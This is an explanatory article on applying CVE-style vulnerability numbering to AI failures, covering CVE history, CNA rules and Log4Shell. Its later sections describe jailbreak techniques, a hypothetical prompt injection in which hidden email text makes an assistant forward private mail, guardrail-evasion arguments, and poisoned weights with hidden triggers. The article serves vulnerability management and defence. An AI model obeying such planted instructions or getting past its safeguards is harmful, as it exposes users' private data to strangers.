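# CVE-style identifiers for AI system failures

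## How software flaws get CVE numbers

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list of security flaws in software and hardware. Each listed flaw has one number, such as CVE-2021-44228, and a short entry, the CVE Record, which describes the flaw and names at least one product it affects. MITRE, a not-for-profit company that works for the US government, started the list in 1999 and still runs it. Software makers, security teams and governments use the numbers mainly to be sure they are talking about the same flaw.

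People would also like to cite the failures of AI systems by number. A chatbot may give instructions that its developer trained it to refuse, or an AI assistant may obey a command that a stranger hid in a web page. Many such failures occur only in some runs, depend on the wording of a prompt, and disappear or return when the developer updates the model. Since 2020, researchers have asked whether CVE-style numbers suit such failures. AI tools that find flaws in ordinary software are a separate subject, though they have greatly increased the CVE Program's workload.

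### Three names for one flaw

MITRE's own security staff were the first to need a common list of software flaws, because they monitored the company's network with scanners and intrusion detectors from several vendors, and each tool had its own catalogue of known flaws under its own names. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) gives the example of a 1991 flaw that let intruders into shared file systems by guessing an internal file label. One vendor's database listed it as "nfs-guess", another vendor's scanner listed it as "NFS file handle guessing check", and the public warning used the title of the patches that fixed it. Only an expert who read all the descriptions could tell that these names referred to the same flaw. Counts of flaws in this family also differed, with one scanner running 13 checks, one database returning 20 entries and another returning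 4. Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000) reported a web-server flaw with ten names across vendors' databases.

A shared list also saves labour. *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey and colleagues, 1999) points out that translating directly between N databases takes on the order of N² mappings, but only N if each database maps to one common list. Ten databases would need 45 mappings without the list and ten with it.

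Mann and Christey designed the list to be only a "logical bridge" between databases, so that each database could keep its own severity ratings, test methods and categories. They also chose not to wait for an agreed classification of flaws, noting that chemists had a plain list of 33 elements more than 80 years before Mendeleev arranged the elements in a table.

Mann and Christey still had to decide how broad each entry should be, just as someone listing animals must decide whether to have one entry for bears or separate entries for grizzly and Kodiak bears. They chose a level narrower than "buffer overflow" (a program writing past the end of the memory set aside for its data) but broader than each individual fault in each piece of software. They based this choice on what existing security tools already listed rather than on a theory, and the program has had to revisit it since.

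MITRE's draft list contained 663 flaws by April 1999. An editorial board with members from tool vendors, universities and other organisations then began vetting candidates, and the public list opened that year with 321 entries, according to *CVE* (Rijo, 2026).

### Who may assign a number

Hundreds of organisations now assign CVE IDs. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August 2026, set out the program's hierarchy. The CVE Board approves the rules and makes the final decision in disputes over which organisation covers what. Its members come from government and industry; the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for August list attendees from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and from companies such as GitHub and F5. MITRE administers the program as its Secretariat. Below the Board, organisations called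 Top-Level Roots supervise Roots, which in turn supervise groups of CNAs.

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign most CVE numbers. Many are software suppliers that number flaws in their own products. Others are research groups, national response teams or companies that run bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. Each CNA has a published scope, which may be as simple as "Supplier X's products only", and must not assign numbers outside it. CNAs of last resort, such as MITRE, have broader scopes and handle cases that other CNAs do not.

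A researcher who finds a flaw in a company's router does not normally get to number it. The request goes first to the CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the supplier, which has a right of first refusal. If the flaw is already public, the CNA loses that right if it has announced in advance that it will not assign a number, or if it declines or fails to answer within 72 hours. A Root must then decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root finds one, it must direct a CNA of last resort or another suitable CNA to assign a number within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. In theory, an unresponsive supplier can therefore delay a number for a public flaw by about six days.

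Suppliers have more power over flaws that are not yet public. If the supplier's CNA concludes that no vulnerability exists, the requester has to open a dispute. If the CNA accepts that the flaw is real but chooses not to number it, the requester can ask a CNA of last resort. Since the August 2026 revision, a CNA must offer a way to request a number without agreeing to terms that restrict assignment and publication. A CNA that doesn't offer one loses its right of first refusal.

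Anyone may dispute a decision, including the decision that a flaw exists. The parties should first try to settle the dispute themselves. A published record under dispute can stay on the list with a "disputed" tag and an explanation. A CNA can also reject, merge or split records later. When a CNA has made a good-faith effort and still cannot decide, the rules favour assigning a number so that people can discuss the problem under one name.

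### What counts as a vulnerability, and as one vulnerability

Under the CVE Program's definition, a product has a vulnerability if someone can use a weakness in it, or several weaknesses together, to harm confidentiality (who can read data), integrity (who can change it) or availability (whether the system works when people need it). The definition also covers any set of "conditions or behaviors" that allows the violation of a security policy, written or unwritten. A bug with no security effect should not get a number. If the supplier concludes that its product has a vulnerability, other CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should accept that.

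The second half of the definition is open to argument because it depends on what the product's makers and users expected of it. The Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute (HSSEDI), a research centre that MITRE runs for the US government, looked for ways to speed up assignment. Its *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016) estimated that about 15 percent of the numbers MITRE assigned required an investigation of the product's security model. One suggested shortcut was to accept a finder's claim if the vendor agreed or if somebody had demonstrated harm. This could produce wrong numbers, which cost people money long after someone corrects them. HSSEDI warned that customers would demand patches for behaviour that the designers had chosen on purpose, security tools would copy the mistaken entry, and a firm under strict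 payment-card rules might remove software that worked properly.

A CVE Record must identify at least one product as affected or possibly affected, state the type or cause of the vulnerability, describe it in English prose, and link to at least one public reference other than itself. It should also give enough detail to distinguish the flaw from similar ones, and list the fixed versions. A special tag marks flaws in products that exist only as hosted services, which run on the supplier's computers and reach customers over the internet. In 2016 such flaws got no CVE number, on the grounds that customers could do nothing about them. The change matters for AI because many commercial models run only as hosted services.

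Deciding how many CVE IDs to assign is harder than describing the flaws. Until HSSEDI's proposal, analysts counted flaws by type. If a researcher reported five buffer overflows in the same version of a program, all five shared one CVE ID, while a buffer overflow and a permissions error got two. HSSEDI found that this no longer worked because security specialists did not agree on what a type was. Some sorted flaws by cause, others by effect or by the attacker's method, and determining the exact type took research that many people would not do.

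HSSEDI proposed giving two problems separate numbers if one can be fixed without fixing the other, and a shared number if not or if nobody can tell. The institute expected the change to cut processing time by about 10 percent but leave less technical detail in the entries. The current rules use this test and call it "independently fixable". The five buffer overflows would now normally get five numbers if a programmer could repair each one separately. When one error occurs only because of another, such as an overflow caused by a miscalculation, the two count as one vulnerability.

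The same reasoning applies across products. Twenty products that contain the same faulty library share one CVE number, but if twenty companies make the same mistake in code they each wrote independently, the CNA should assign twenty numbers. This test works only if a flaw can be fixed and someone can tell where the fix begins and ends.

### Log4Shell, from report to patch

The Log4Shell flaw shows how the parts work together. Log4j is a free Java library from the Apache Software Foundation that a vast number of programs use to write logs, such as records of who connected to a server and what they typed. A feature in version 2 searched the logged text for special expressions and replaced them with values fetched from elsewhere, including other computers. An attacker could type such an expression into anything the server would log, such as a user name, and the library could then fetch and run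 the attacker's code.

Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team reported this flaw privately to Apache on 24 November 2021. Apache is a CNA for its own projects, so it didn't need anyone's permission to reserve CVE-2021-44228 two days later. The number had no public details attached yet and was useful only to the few people preparing a fix. Attack code circulated publicly on 9 December. Apache published the record the next day, with a new version of the library, 2.15.0.

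Log4j was part of products from hundreds of companies, and many of their customers had never heard of it. Because all these products shared the faulty code, their makers issued warnings under the same CVE ID. A hospital's IT staff could first search supplier websites, scanner reports and news for that ID and know that every hit concerned the same flaw. They could then compare the vulnerable versions of Log4j listed in the CVE record with an inventory of their own software.

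The record also classified the mistake using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a separate catalogue that lists kinds of weakness rather than the individual instances listed in CVE. Apache chose three classes, including CWE-502, which covers programs that turn outside data into live program objects without checking it first. The US standards agency NIST, which builds the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) on top of the CVE list, added CWE-917, which covers programs that evaluate expressions an attacker can write. Developers can use a class to learn what to look for in their own code, and network staff can use it to get an idea of what to block, although it does not help anyone find the affected server.

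Log4Shell then received a severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10 and counts 9.0 and above as critical. It scored 10.0 because the attack worked over the network, was easy to carry out, and required neither an account on the target nor any action by a victim. A security manager could use that score to justify pulling people off other work.

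Finally, the patch gave defenders a version number to check their repairs against. The first patched version, 2.15.0, left some configurations vulnerable, so Apache assigned the remaining flaw its own number, CVE-2021-45046, and fixed it in version 2.16.0. Defenders who had closed the ticket for the first number could see from the second that they had more to fix. Apache initially gave the second flaw a severity score of 3.7, then raised it to 9.0 within days as researchers found worse ways to exploit it, but the CVE ID stayed the same.

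### A name is not a rank

This separation of name from score dates from the start of CVE. Baker and colleagues warned in 1999 that a CVE name should not be taken to indicate severity. Trivial and catastrophic flaws get numbers in the same format, and the digits after the year do not indicate how serious a flaw is. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable told people who handle the records daily that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but an organisation needs other information to decide whether to fix it first. This includes whether attackers are using the flaw and whether they can reach the organisation's systems.

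The distinction has become more important as the list has grown. The program had 502 CNAs at the end of March and 327,000 records in mid-April, with CISA as its sole sponsor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to 109,348 records published between January and 5 December 2026, compared with 47,801 in all of 2025. November 2026 had 17,223, nearly six times as many as November 2025.

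Forecasters did not expect this increase. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, attributed almost all of the early excess to two organisations that were publishing more CVEs, and in May raised the year's forecast to 65,632. The count passed that figure in September. By November the main explanation was AI. According to Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck, cited in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), AI-assisted searching accounts for most new CVEs. VulnCheck also found that the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 percent.

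The vast majority of these are ordinary software flaws, and their number does not measure how often AI systems themselves fail. It does show how little spare capacity the program has for a new and harder kind of case. Participants in the July forum described duplicate reports, false positives and findings that an AI tool had made up. Daniel Larson of CISA said that CNAs of last resort have to decide cases with incomplete technical information, sometimes about abandoned projects with no obvious owner, while overloaded suppliers struggle to confirm reports in time.

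The NVD is under the same pressure. NIST used to try to add details such as severity scores and product lists to every CVE (NIST, 2026). It did this for nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Since 15 April 2026 it has prioritized records that meet set criteria and listed the rest without immediate analysis. It has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has already supplied one. NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference that week, "Our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). CISA has turned its attention to quality, and in September it released a white paper on improving CVE data, which is outlined in *Change on Horizon for CVE Program* (gHale, 2026).

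Even in 2016, when things were calmer, MITRE's analysts assigned CVE numbers quickly, with a rule of thumb of five minutes' research for each missing piece of information. That may be enough time to find out which version of a library contains a bug, but it is not much time to establish how often a chatbot fails.

### Language models, prompt injection and jailbreaks

Most of the AI failures at issue involve language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants. A language model is a program built around a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training the model on huge amounts of text. Given some text, the model scores every word or word fragment that might come next. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a word or fragment, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

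The model usually picks the next fragment partly by chance. A candidate with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called temperature. Suppose that, after a dubious request, the model can begin with only two words, and the one that starts a refusal scores 2 points higher than the one that starts a helpful answer. With the same request and the same weights in every run, a model at a temperature of 1 starts to refuse in 88 percent of runs and starts to comply in 12 percent. At a temperature of 0.5, it starts to comply in about 2 percent.

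Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always pick the top-scoring fragment, which removes most of this variation but often not all of it. A server processes many users' requests together, and how it groups them can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. When two fragments have nearly equal scores, this occasionally changes which one is picked. Developers also replace the model behind a product from time to time, sometimes under the same name. A tester who reports a failure therefore has to state the model version, the input, the settings and the failure rate, which is the share of runs in which the output was bad.

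A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to block. The user might present a forbidden request as a scene in a novel, or spread it over several innocent-looking questions. In prompt injection, a model treats part of its input as instructions when its operator never intended it to. For example, an email might contain a hidden line telling the recipient's AI assistant to forward the contents of the inbox. If the recipient asks for a summary, the assistant has to read the message and may follow the hidden instruction. The user is typically the victim of an injection, whereas a jailbreak is typically the user's own attempt to get past the safeguards.

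Log4Shell was roughly similar to a prompt injection in that software acted on text it was only supposed to record. But Apache's programmers could find the code that did this and remove it. A language model has no separate code that decides which words are instructions. It uses the same weights to follow an attacker's instructions as it does to follow its operator's, and a developer who retrains the model or filters its input may only make the failure rarer.

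## What the CVE rules say about a model's behaviour

The CNA Operational Rules mention artificial intelligence only once. In the current version, rule 4.2.3 says that a CNA must not base an assignment decision solely on the type of technology, with examples including cloud services, artificial intelligence and machine learning. A CNA therefore cannot reject a report just because the faulty product is a language model. When this principle was new, the CVE Program (2024) summarized it at a CNA workshop as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" But a CNA must still determine that a vulnerability exists before assigning an identifier, and the only rules it has for doing so were written for software in general.

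Consider three invented reports:

- The loader report: a code library opens model files in a format that can hold program instructions as well as weights. A researcher shows that a file downloaded from the internet can run commands on the computer of whoever opens it.
- The email report: an AI assistant can read its owner's mail and send replies. A researcher sends it a message with hidden text, and the assistant forwards private mail to a stranger.
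- The dose report: in a few runs out of a hundred, a medical chatbot gives ten times the correct dose of a common painkiller for a child. Nobody has tampered with the chatbot or its sources.

The rules do not discuss models, so applying them to these reports requires interpretation, and most of the relevant rules use "should" or "may" rather than "must". Under the most natural reading, the loader report would get a CVE number, the email report would also get one, though that is more debatable, and the dose report would be rejected.

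### Security harm and other harm

Rule 4.1.2 excludes bugs with no security effect. Its examples of security effects are more access for an attacker, less availability for users, or some other violation of security policy.

The loader report passes easily because the attacker gains control of a computer. The CVE number is assigned to the library rather than the malicious file, because general-purpose malicious code is not a vulnerability under rule 4.1.7. The library's makers might argue that their manual warns users not to open files from strangers. A CNA may accept that defence for default settings whose dangers are well documented and widely known, but it should treat defaults that an attacker can exploit directly as vulnerabilities. If the library opens such files by default, both provisions apply and the CNA has to use its judgement.

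In the email report, a stranger gets to read private mail, which is a loss of confidentiality. This would probably count as a vulnerability even if the assistant's maker argued that the model only did what models do with text. Default settings that lead to surprising security behaviour should also count as vulnerabilities, and few people expect an assistant to send their mail to a new address without asking. The answer would change if the maker had included a confirmation step and the owner had switched it off despite clear documentation.

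A CNA would probably refuse the dose report, even though it could describe the deadliest of these problems. Nobody gains access to anything and the service stays up, so the report could qualify only under the phrase about security policy, which covers unwritten policies too. Every medical chatbot arguably has an unwritten policy against dangerous doses, but that policy is about safety, and the rules limit the program to "technical, cybersecurity Vulnerabilities".

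The CVE Program took some time to reach a similar view. In August, the CVE Board (2024) heard that its AI Working Group was still considering whether poor output from an AI product should get a CVE ID. The group was also unsure how to treat a product trained on medical conditions that a customer then uses for business problems. Notes from the CVE Program's October workshop state that "CVE IDs are not assigned for poor LLM responses" (LLM stands for large language model). OpenAI (2025), which assigns CVE IDs for flaws in its own products, likewise has a policy for technical security vulnerabilities.

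A small change to the dose report would reverse the result. Suppose the chatbot looks up doses on the web, and an attacker plants a page with hidden text that makes the chatbot multiply doses by ten. The patient sees the same wrong dose as before, but an attacker can now change the information patients receive. That harms integrity, so the case for a CVE number becomes about as good as in the email report.

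Under the October notes, a model could still warrant a CVE number if it violates an explicit or implicit security policy. The notes also observed that developers are generally not specific about what their models will not generate. Precise published limits give CNAs a standard to judge a model against, so on this reading a developer can avoid some CVE numbers by staying vague. The workshop also discussed whether a model that writes insecure code should itself get a number. Such models also write secure code, and the notes suggest that statistical methods may be needed to settle the question.

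### Filters that everyone knows are imperfect

AI developers try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse some requests and by adding filters, often called guardrails, that check inputs and outputs. Under rule 4.1.6, the ability to get past "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" should not count as a vulnerability. The CVE program clarified the wording in August 2026. Likewise, nobody expects antivirus software to recognise every new virus, so missing one does not by itself reveal a vulnerability in the software.

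If refusal training and guardrails are imperfect techniques of this kind, the rule excludes most jailbreaks. It gives two examples of exceptions. One is a specific vulnerability in an implementation of the technique. For instance, a filter might have an ordinary bug, fixable in the ordinary way, that makes it read only the first 10,000 characters of a prompt, so an attacker can put the forbidden request after them.

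The other exception is for techniques that are "fundamentally ineffective", but the rule sets no threshold for this. A filter that stops 99 percent of attempts is useful against casual users, but an attacker who can make 300 independent attempts has a 95 percent chance of getting through at least once. A CNA therefore has to choose whether to judge the filter against casual users or persistent attackers before it can decide whether the filter is fundamentally ineffective.

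The maker of the email assistant could also appeal to this rule by saying that its filter for hidden instructions missed one, but the filter and the leak are better treated separately. When a virus gets past antivirus software and takes over a mail program through a bug, the mail program has a vulnerability even if the antivirus software does not. Likewise, the assistant's ability to send private mail to a stranger is a problem with or without a filter.

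The program's AI Working Group seems to make about the same distinction. According to Keller's *No CVE, no problem*, a blog post for the security company Zafran, one of the group's early conclusions is that prompt injections that amount to bypassing a detector generally do not qualify for a CVE number, whereas those that produce a classic weakness, such as exposing personal data, can. This account is second-hand, but it fits the wording of rule 4.1.6 well.

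### Changing standards and changing models

Under rule 4.1.13, changes in the world may turn an accepted practice into a vulnerability. The rule's examples are cryptographic algorithms that became unsafe as computers got faster, and protocols that send data without encryption, which people gradually stopped accepting. One of the records it lists, CVE-2004-2761, concerns MD5, an algorithm that computes a short fingerprint of a file. MD5 still does what its designers specified, but attackers can now make two different files with the same fingerprint.

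A CNA could use this rule to reconsider failures of AI safeguards as models become more capable. Security staff had little interest in a trick that got a chatbot to write a rude poem, but they may feel differently if the same trick gets a newer model to write working attack code. The rule probably does not help the dose report, though, because it does not remove the need for a security impact. Encryption and fingerprints were already security matters before people changed their view of how risky the old methods were.

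The working group told the CVE Board in August 2024 that developers often update AI services at least daily, and asked how a record could identify the affected version. It compared this to a problem CVE already had with cloud services. The current rules allow a record to identify an affected product by dates as well as by version numbers, so a record for the email report could list the assistant as affected from 3 to 12 March even if its maker never published a version number.

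That record would need the tag for hosted services, unless customers could also run the assistant on their own machines and the flaw affected both versions.

Users of a hosted assistant cannot install a patch, but they can check whether their mail leaked during those ten days. Microsoft set a precedent for such identifiers in June 2024, when it began publishing CVE IDs for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers did not need to act. By December, the CVE Board (2024) was discussing Google's adoption of a similar practice.

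### Counting by input, behaviour or cause

Suppose a CNA accepts the email report and has to decide how many vulnerabilities there are. Researchers then hide one text in an email, one in a calendar invitation and one in a PDF, and try each on two assistants that different companies have built on the same model. All six attempts succeed. The email and the invitation make both assistants forward private mail, while the PDF makes them delete calendar entries.

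| How the CNA groups the six results | What gets a number | CVE IDs |
|---|---|---|
| By triggering input | Each hidden text | 3 |
| By behaviour | Forwarding mail, deleting entries | 2 |
| By cause, if the cause is the model | The shared model's failure to separate instructions from data | 1 |
| By cause, if the cause is the product | Each assistant that acts without asking its owner | 2 |

In ordinary software, the "independently fixable" test (rule 4.2.11) usually determines the count, because a repair changes a particular piece of code. Here, every grouping in the table has a matching repair. A filter that detects the text in the PDF would not catch the email. Requiring approval before the assistant sends mail stops the forwarding but not the deletions, and a general confirmation step in one company's product does not protect the other company's customers. The developer of the shared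 model could retrain it and make all six attacks rarer, perhaps without stopping any of them completely. The count depends on which repair the CNA considers, and the rules do not specify how to choose one.

It can be hard to tell whether two reports of an AI failure describe the same flaw, which makes CVE numbers much less useful as names. Two researchers may believe they have found different flaws because they used different prompts, while the developer sees one known weakness in the model. An assistant may also leak mail for two unrelated reasons that look the same from outside.

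Grouping failures by input works worst, since an attacker can reword a prompt indefinitely. Grouping by cause fits the rules best, because a CVE Record must state the type or cause of the vulnerability, with a temporary exception if the CNA cannot yet determine it. But often nobody knows the cause of a failure like the one in the dose report. The same weights produce both the wrong dose and the right one, and a tester can observe the input and the behaviour without knowing which part of the model is responsible.

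The rules set opposite defaults for two kinds of uncertainty. If a CNA cannot tell whether two problems are independently fixable, it should assign one number (rule 4.2.12). If it cannot tell whether two products share the vulnerable code, it should assign different numbers (rule 4.2.13). Both doubts can arise at once when a company downloads an open model and trains it further, which may change many of the weights slightly. The altered model may or may not fail for the same reason as the original. The rules refer to shared code without specifying whether weights count as code. It seems sensible to treat an exact copy of a model like a shared library, with one number for all the products that contain it, but it is much harder to decide whether an altered copy needs its own number.

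Under rule 4.2.8, when a fix is incomplete, a CNA may keep the existing number or treat what remains as a new vulnerability. Suppose the email assistant leaked in one run out of five before an update and leaks in one run out of a thousand afterwards. One CNA could keep the old number and another could issue a new one, and both would be following the rules.

### One number for prompt injection, or one per product

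Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality or specification. If there is a secure way to use that functionality or specification, the CNA must assign a separate number to each known vulnerable product, since each maker could have used it securely. If there is no secure way, the CNA must assign a single number. If the CNA is uncertain, it should assign one number per product.

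In the loader report, the library's makers could have chosen a file format that holds only weights, so each library that made the mistake should get its own CVE number. With MD5, the algorithm itself is the problem, so one number can cover the weakness wherever people rely on MD5 for digital signatures.

Whether prompt injection should get a single CVE identifier depends on whether a language model can be used securely with text from strangers. The argument for a single identifier is that a model cannot reliably distinguish its operator's instructions from a stranger's, and that retraining may only make the failure rarer.

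In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev of NIST argues mathematically that for any policy on acceptable prompts, some prompts will evade it. If this were proved, it would support the view that no maker can rely on a filter to make its assistant secure.

The argument starts with a policy that blocks some set of prompts. This set is infinite because an attacker can always lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting a harmless request in front of it and telling the model to ignore that request. The argument then adapts a result by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement "no program of n bits or fewer outputs this prompt" is true of all but finitely many prompts in the set.

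A program could go through every blocked prompt and every possible proof, and output the first prompt for which a proof-checker accepts a proof that no program of n bits or fewer can output it. As n grows, this program gets longer only because it has to contain n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits. If the checker accepted such a proof, this short program would output a prompt that had been proved impossible for any program of a million bits or fewer to output. A reliable checker can therefore never accept such a proof, even though the statement is true of almost every prompt in the set.

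This is a sound way to show that some truths about prompts have no proof, but those truths concern the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, not whether a filter would stop it. Vassilev defines the set that the program searches as the prompts the policy already blocks. A filter that refused every prompt would satisfy the theorem, so the conclusion about evasion does not follow.

Vassilev's practical evidence is more persuasive. Attackers can hide their intent in poems, role-play, pictures made of letters, or conversations that escalate gradually, and Vassilev cites work in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. This is a good reason to expect future filters to fail too, though it does not prove that they must. Vassilev recommends continually searching for new adversarial prompts and updating the policy to cover them.

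*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a more useful result about a guard that inspects each output of a model that can produce any finite text. Such a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide, for each text, whether the policy forbids it. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but in general a ban on programs that do harm when run does not, because no algorithm can predict what every program will do.

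When no such algorithm exists, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a programmer could list and correct them all, and the corrected guard would be such an algorithm. The proof sets no minimum for how often mistakes happen in practice. It also does not apply to a model whose outputs have a maximum length, since somebody could in principle list them all. A guard can therefore be inherently imperfect, in the sense of rule 4.1.6, without being fundamentally ineffective.

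Amer and colleagues also suggest a way around the problem: controlling what a system does instead of judging what it writes. A monitor that sees every action a running program takes, and can stop any of them, can exactly enforce a ban on named actions. In the email report, the assistant could read hostile mail as long as ordinary software stopped it from sending anything to a new address without approval from the assistant's owner. The hidden text might still fool the model, but the stranger would get nothing that way.

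This protection is only as good as the list of forbidden actions. The assistant might still put a private detail into a reply that its owner approves without reading closely. The protection also makes the assistant less convenient. There may be no secure way to design an assistant that must act freely on strangers' messages while holding private data.

Whether to assign a single CVE number or one per assistant depends on what counts as the functionality. If the functionality is producing text from mixed sources, makers can use it securely by limiting what the text can trigger, and each assistant without such limits should get its own number. If it is acting without supervision on untrusted text, a single number might be right. The first reading is more plausible because the makers of assistants choose the permissions. A CNA that is still unsure should assign separate numbers anyway.

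At least one published record follows this pattern. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the code-hosting product GitLab. It let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (a type of discussion page). Like any other CVE Record, this one names one product and the range of affected versions. The disadvantage is that thousands of assistants with the same weakness could each need their own CVE number.

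### NVIDIA's case against numbering models

The chip maker NVIDIA, whose security staff also test AI systems, makes the strongest objection to listing models themselves as vulnerable products. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* sorts most proposed CVEs for models into three categories. The first is flaws in the application or in the framework (the software that loads and runs the model). The second is supply-chain problems, such as a tampered file or a poisoned training set, which other security measures track better. The third is statistical behaviours, such as bias, memorised training data or susceptibility to adversarial prompts, which application designers have to allow for.

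NVIDIA would ask two questions before giving a model a CVE number. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property? And is the problem specific enough to this model that a CVE number would help people find and fix it, rather than an example of all models' vulnerability to a known type of attack? NVIDIA expects the answer to both to be no in almost all cases.

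NVIDIA compares models with databases. A careless website may paste a visitor's text straight into a database command, which lets the visitor extend the command and extract data. The database has worked as designed, so the fault lies with the website. NVIDIA applies the same reasoning to attacks that copy a model by sending it many queries, infer what was in its training data, or use prompts to get around its refusals. In each case, it blames the application for failing to control access or detect malicious queries.

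Deliberately poisoned weights are the exception. Someone who tampers with training can implant a hidden trigger that makes an image classifier, for example, mislabel any picture containing a certain mark. The result is a specific file that people can identify and replace, and NVIDIA accepts that it may deserve a CVE number. Rule 4.1.8 also allows a CNA to treat a product modified to become malicious as a vulnerability.

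NVIDIA's position would change little in the three test reports. The loader report leads to a CVE number for the framework, the email report leads to one for the assistant, and the dose report describes a statistical behaviour. The disagreement is mainly about whether a model that nobody has deliberately tampered with can ever be the product named in the record.

Rule 4.2.3 does not settle this by itself. It stops a CNA from rejecting a report because the product is a model, but NVIDIA gives other reasons: the model works as intended, and a CVE ID would not help anyone. Participants in a 2024 workshop applied the draft rules to examples of AI "vulnerabilities" and concluded that there was no reason not to assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities in large language models (CVE Board, 2024). The workshop notes do not list the examples that qualified, so they are better evidence against excluding language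 models altogether than for assigning an ID to any particular behaviour.

NVIDIA describes a vulnerability as a weakness that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. This omits the second half of the CVE program's definition, which covers violations of a security policy. Software can allow such violations while working as designed, as MD5 did and as a product with unsafe default settings does. NVIDIA also says that CVEs exist for discrete, fixable weaknesses, but under rule 4.2.7 a CNA should assign a number whether or not a fix is available.

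The comparison with databases is also imperfect. A database lets a website send its command and the visitor's text separately, so a careful programmer can stop the text from becoming part of the command. A language model offers no equally reliable separation. An application developer can limit the damage, which is a good reason to assign the identifier to the application, but the model may still have a weakness of its own.

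NVIDIA's exception for poisoned weights also seems too narrow. Suppose a developer releases an open model, and one version, by accident, obeys hidden instructions far more often than the versions before and after it. Thousands of companies may have built products on that version, and all of them need to replace it. A single CVE number for the model would reach them much as one reached the users of Log4j. The problem is specific to one file and has a remedy, so it appears to pass NVIDIA's second question. The companies need the warning whether or not anyone caused the problem on purpose.

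The tie-breaker in rule 4.4.3 favours assigning a number in borderline cases, where a CNA cannot decide. If a consensus on such cases develops, the program must also consider updating its rules. But the tie-breaker does not apply to the dose report if the CNA is confident that there is no security impact.

NVIDIA is right that most useful CVE identifiers will be for applications or frameworks, and that a record of a model being jailbreakable would be of little use to users, since its competitors are too. But the CVE rules do not support excluding models in general. In *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, Palo Alto Networks agrees that attacks such as poisoning fall outside CVE's traditional scope, but sees this as a gap in the sharing of security information that somebody needs to close.

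### A playbook still in draft

The CVE Program set up its AI Working Group to work out some of these answers. The group began in 2024 as a few extra meetings after the Board's workshop and became a regular forum before the Board voted to create it. By December it had 30 members and was preparing a survey on which AI problems should receive CVE identifiers. At that month's Board meeting, one member called guidance urgent because outside organisations might otherwise shape the scope of CVE for AI. In January, the Board learned that the survey results were "surprisingly mixed", even though the questions were about specific cases (CVE Board, 2025).

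The group then worked on a playbook for sorting reports of AI flaws and assigning CVE IDs. In April 2025 the CVE Program planned a review of the first draft for May, along with a proposal to add AI tags to records. By late June, it expected the first draft in July. The group had also collected existing AI-related CVEs to share with the people who maintain CWE and CVSS.

The Board discussed the draft playbook on 1 October 2025. According to the CVE Program's minutes, the playbook was meant for organisations that release AI products and concentrated on prompt injection and flaws in how model files are loaded. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's view. Board members asked for precise guidance on how vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits differ, and supported adding case studies to the program's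 website. They had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

The program does not appear to have published a final version as of early December 2026. Its July 2026 forum on AI was about AI tools that find flaws in ordinary software, and the August revision of the rules added no guidance specific to models.

Without a playbook, each CNA interprets the general rules itself, and CNAs sometimes disagree. In January 2026 the CVE Program's Board reviewed a dispute in which one CNA initially saw no vulnerability in a reported issue and another eventually published a CVE record for it. Some participants said such decisions can be ambiguous when existing guidance does not clearly cover the case. Members also discussed the frustration of researchers, who often cannot see how a CNA reached its decision.

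## The 2020 thought experiment on CVE numbers for machine learning

Four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University considered many of these questions two years before ChatGPT appeared. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning got CVE IDs. Machine learning, the family of statistical methods that find patterns in data, includes the training of language models, but most of their examples came from image recognition. Two of the four worked at the university's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which passes reports of flaws between the people who find them and the suppliers who must fix them. CERT/CC is also a CNA, so it could have issued CVE IDs for such flaws itself.

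Researchers had been publishing attacks on machine learning since 2004, but they rarely described them in terms that security staff used, and little of the work reached the people who ran the systems. Spring and colleagues hoped that CVE IDs would help the two groups talk to each other. They left out bias and unfairness, which they did not regard as security problems, and ordinary bugs in machine-learning libraries, which the CVE Program already handled without difficulty.

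### A flaw in the method or in one model

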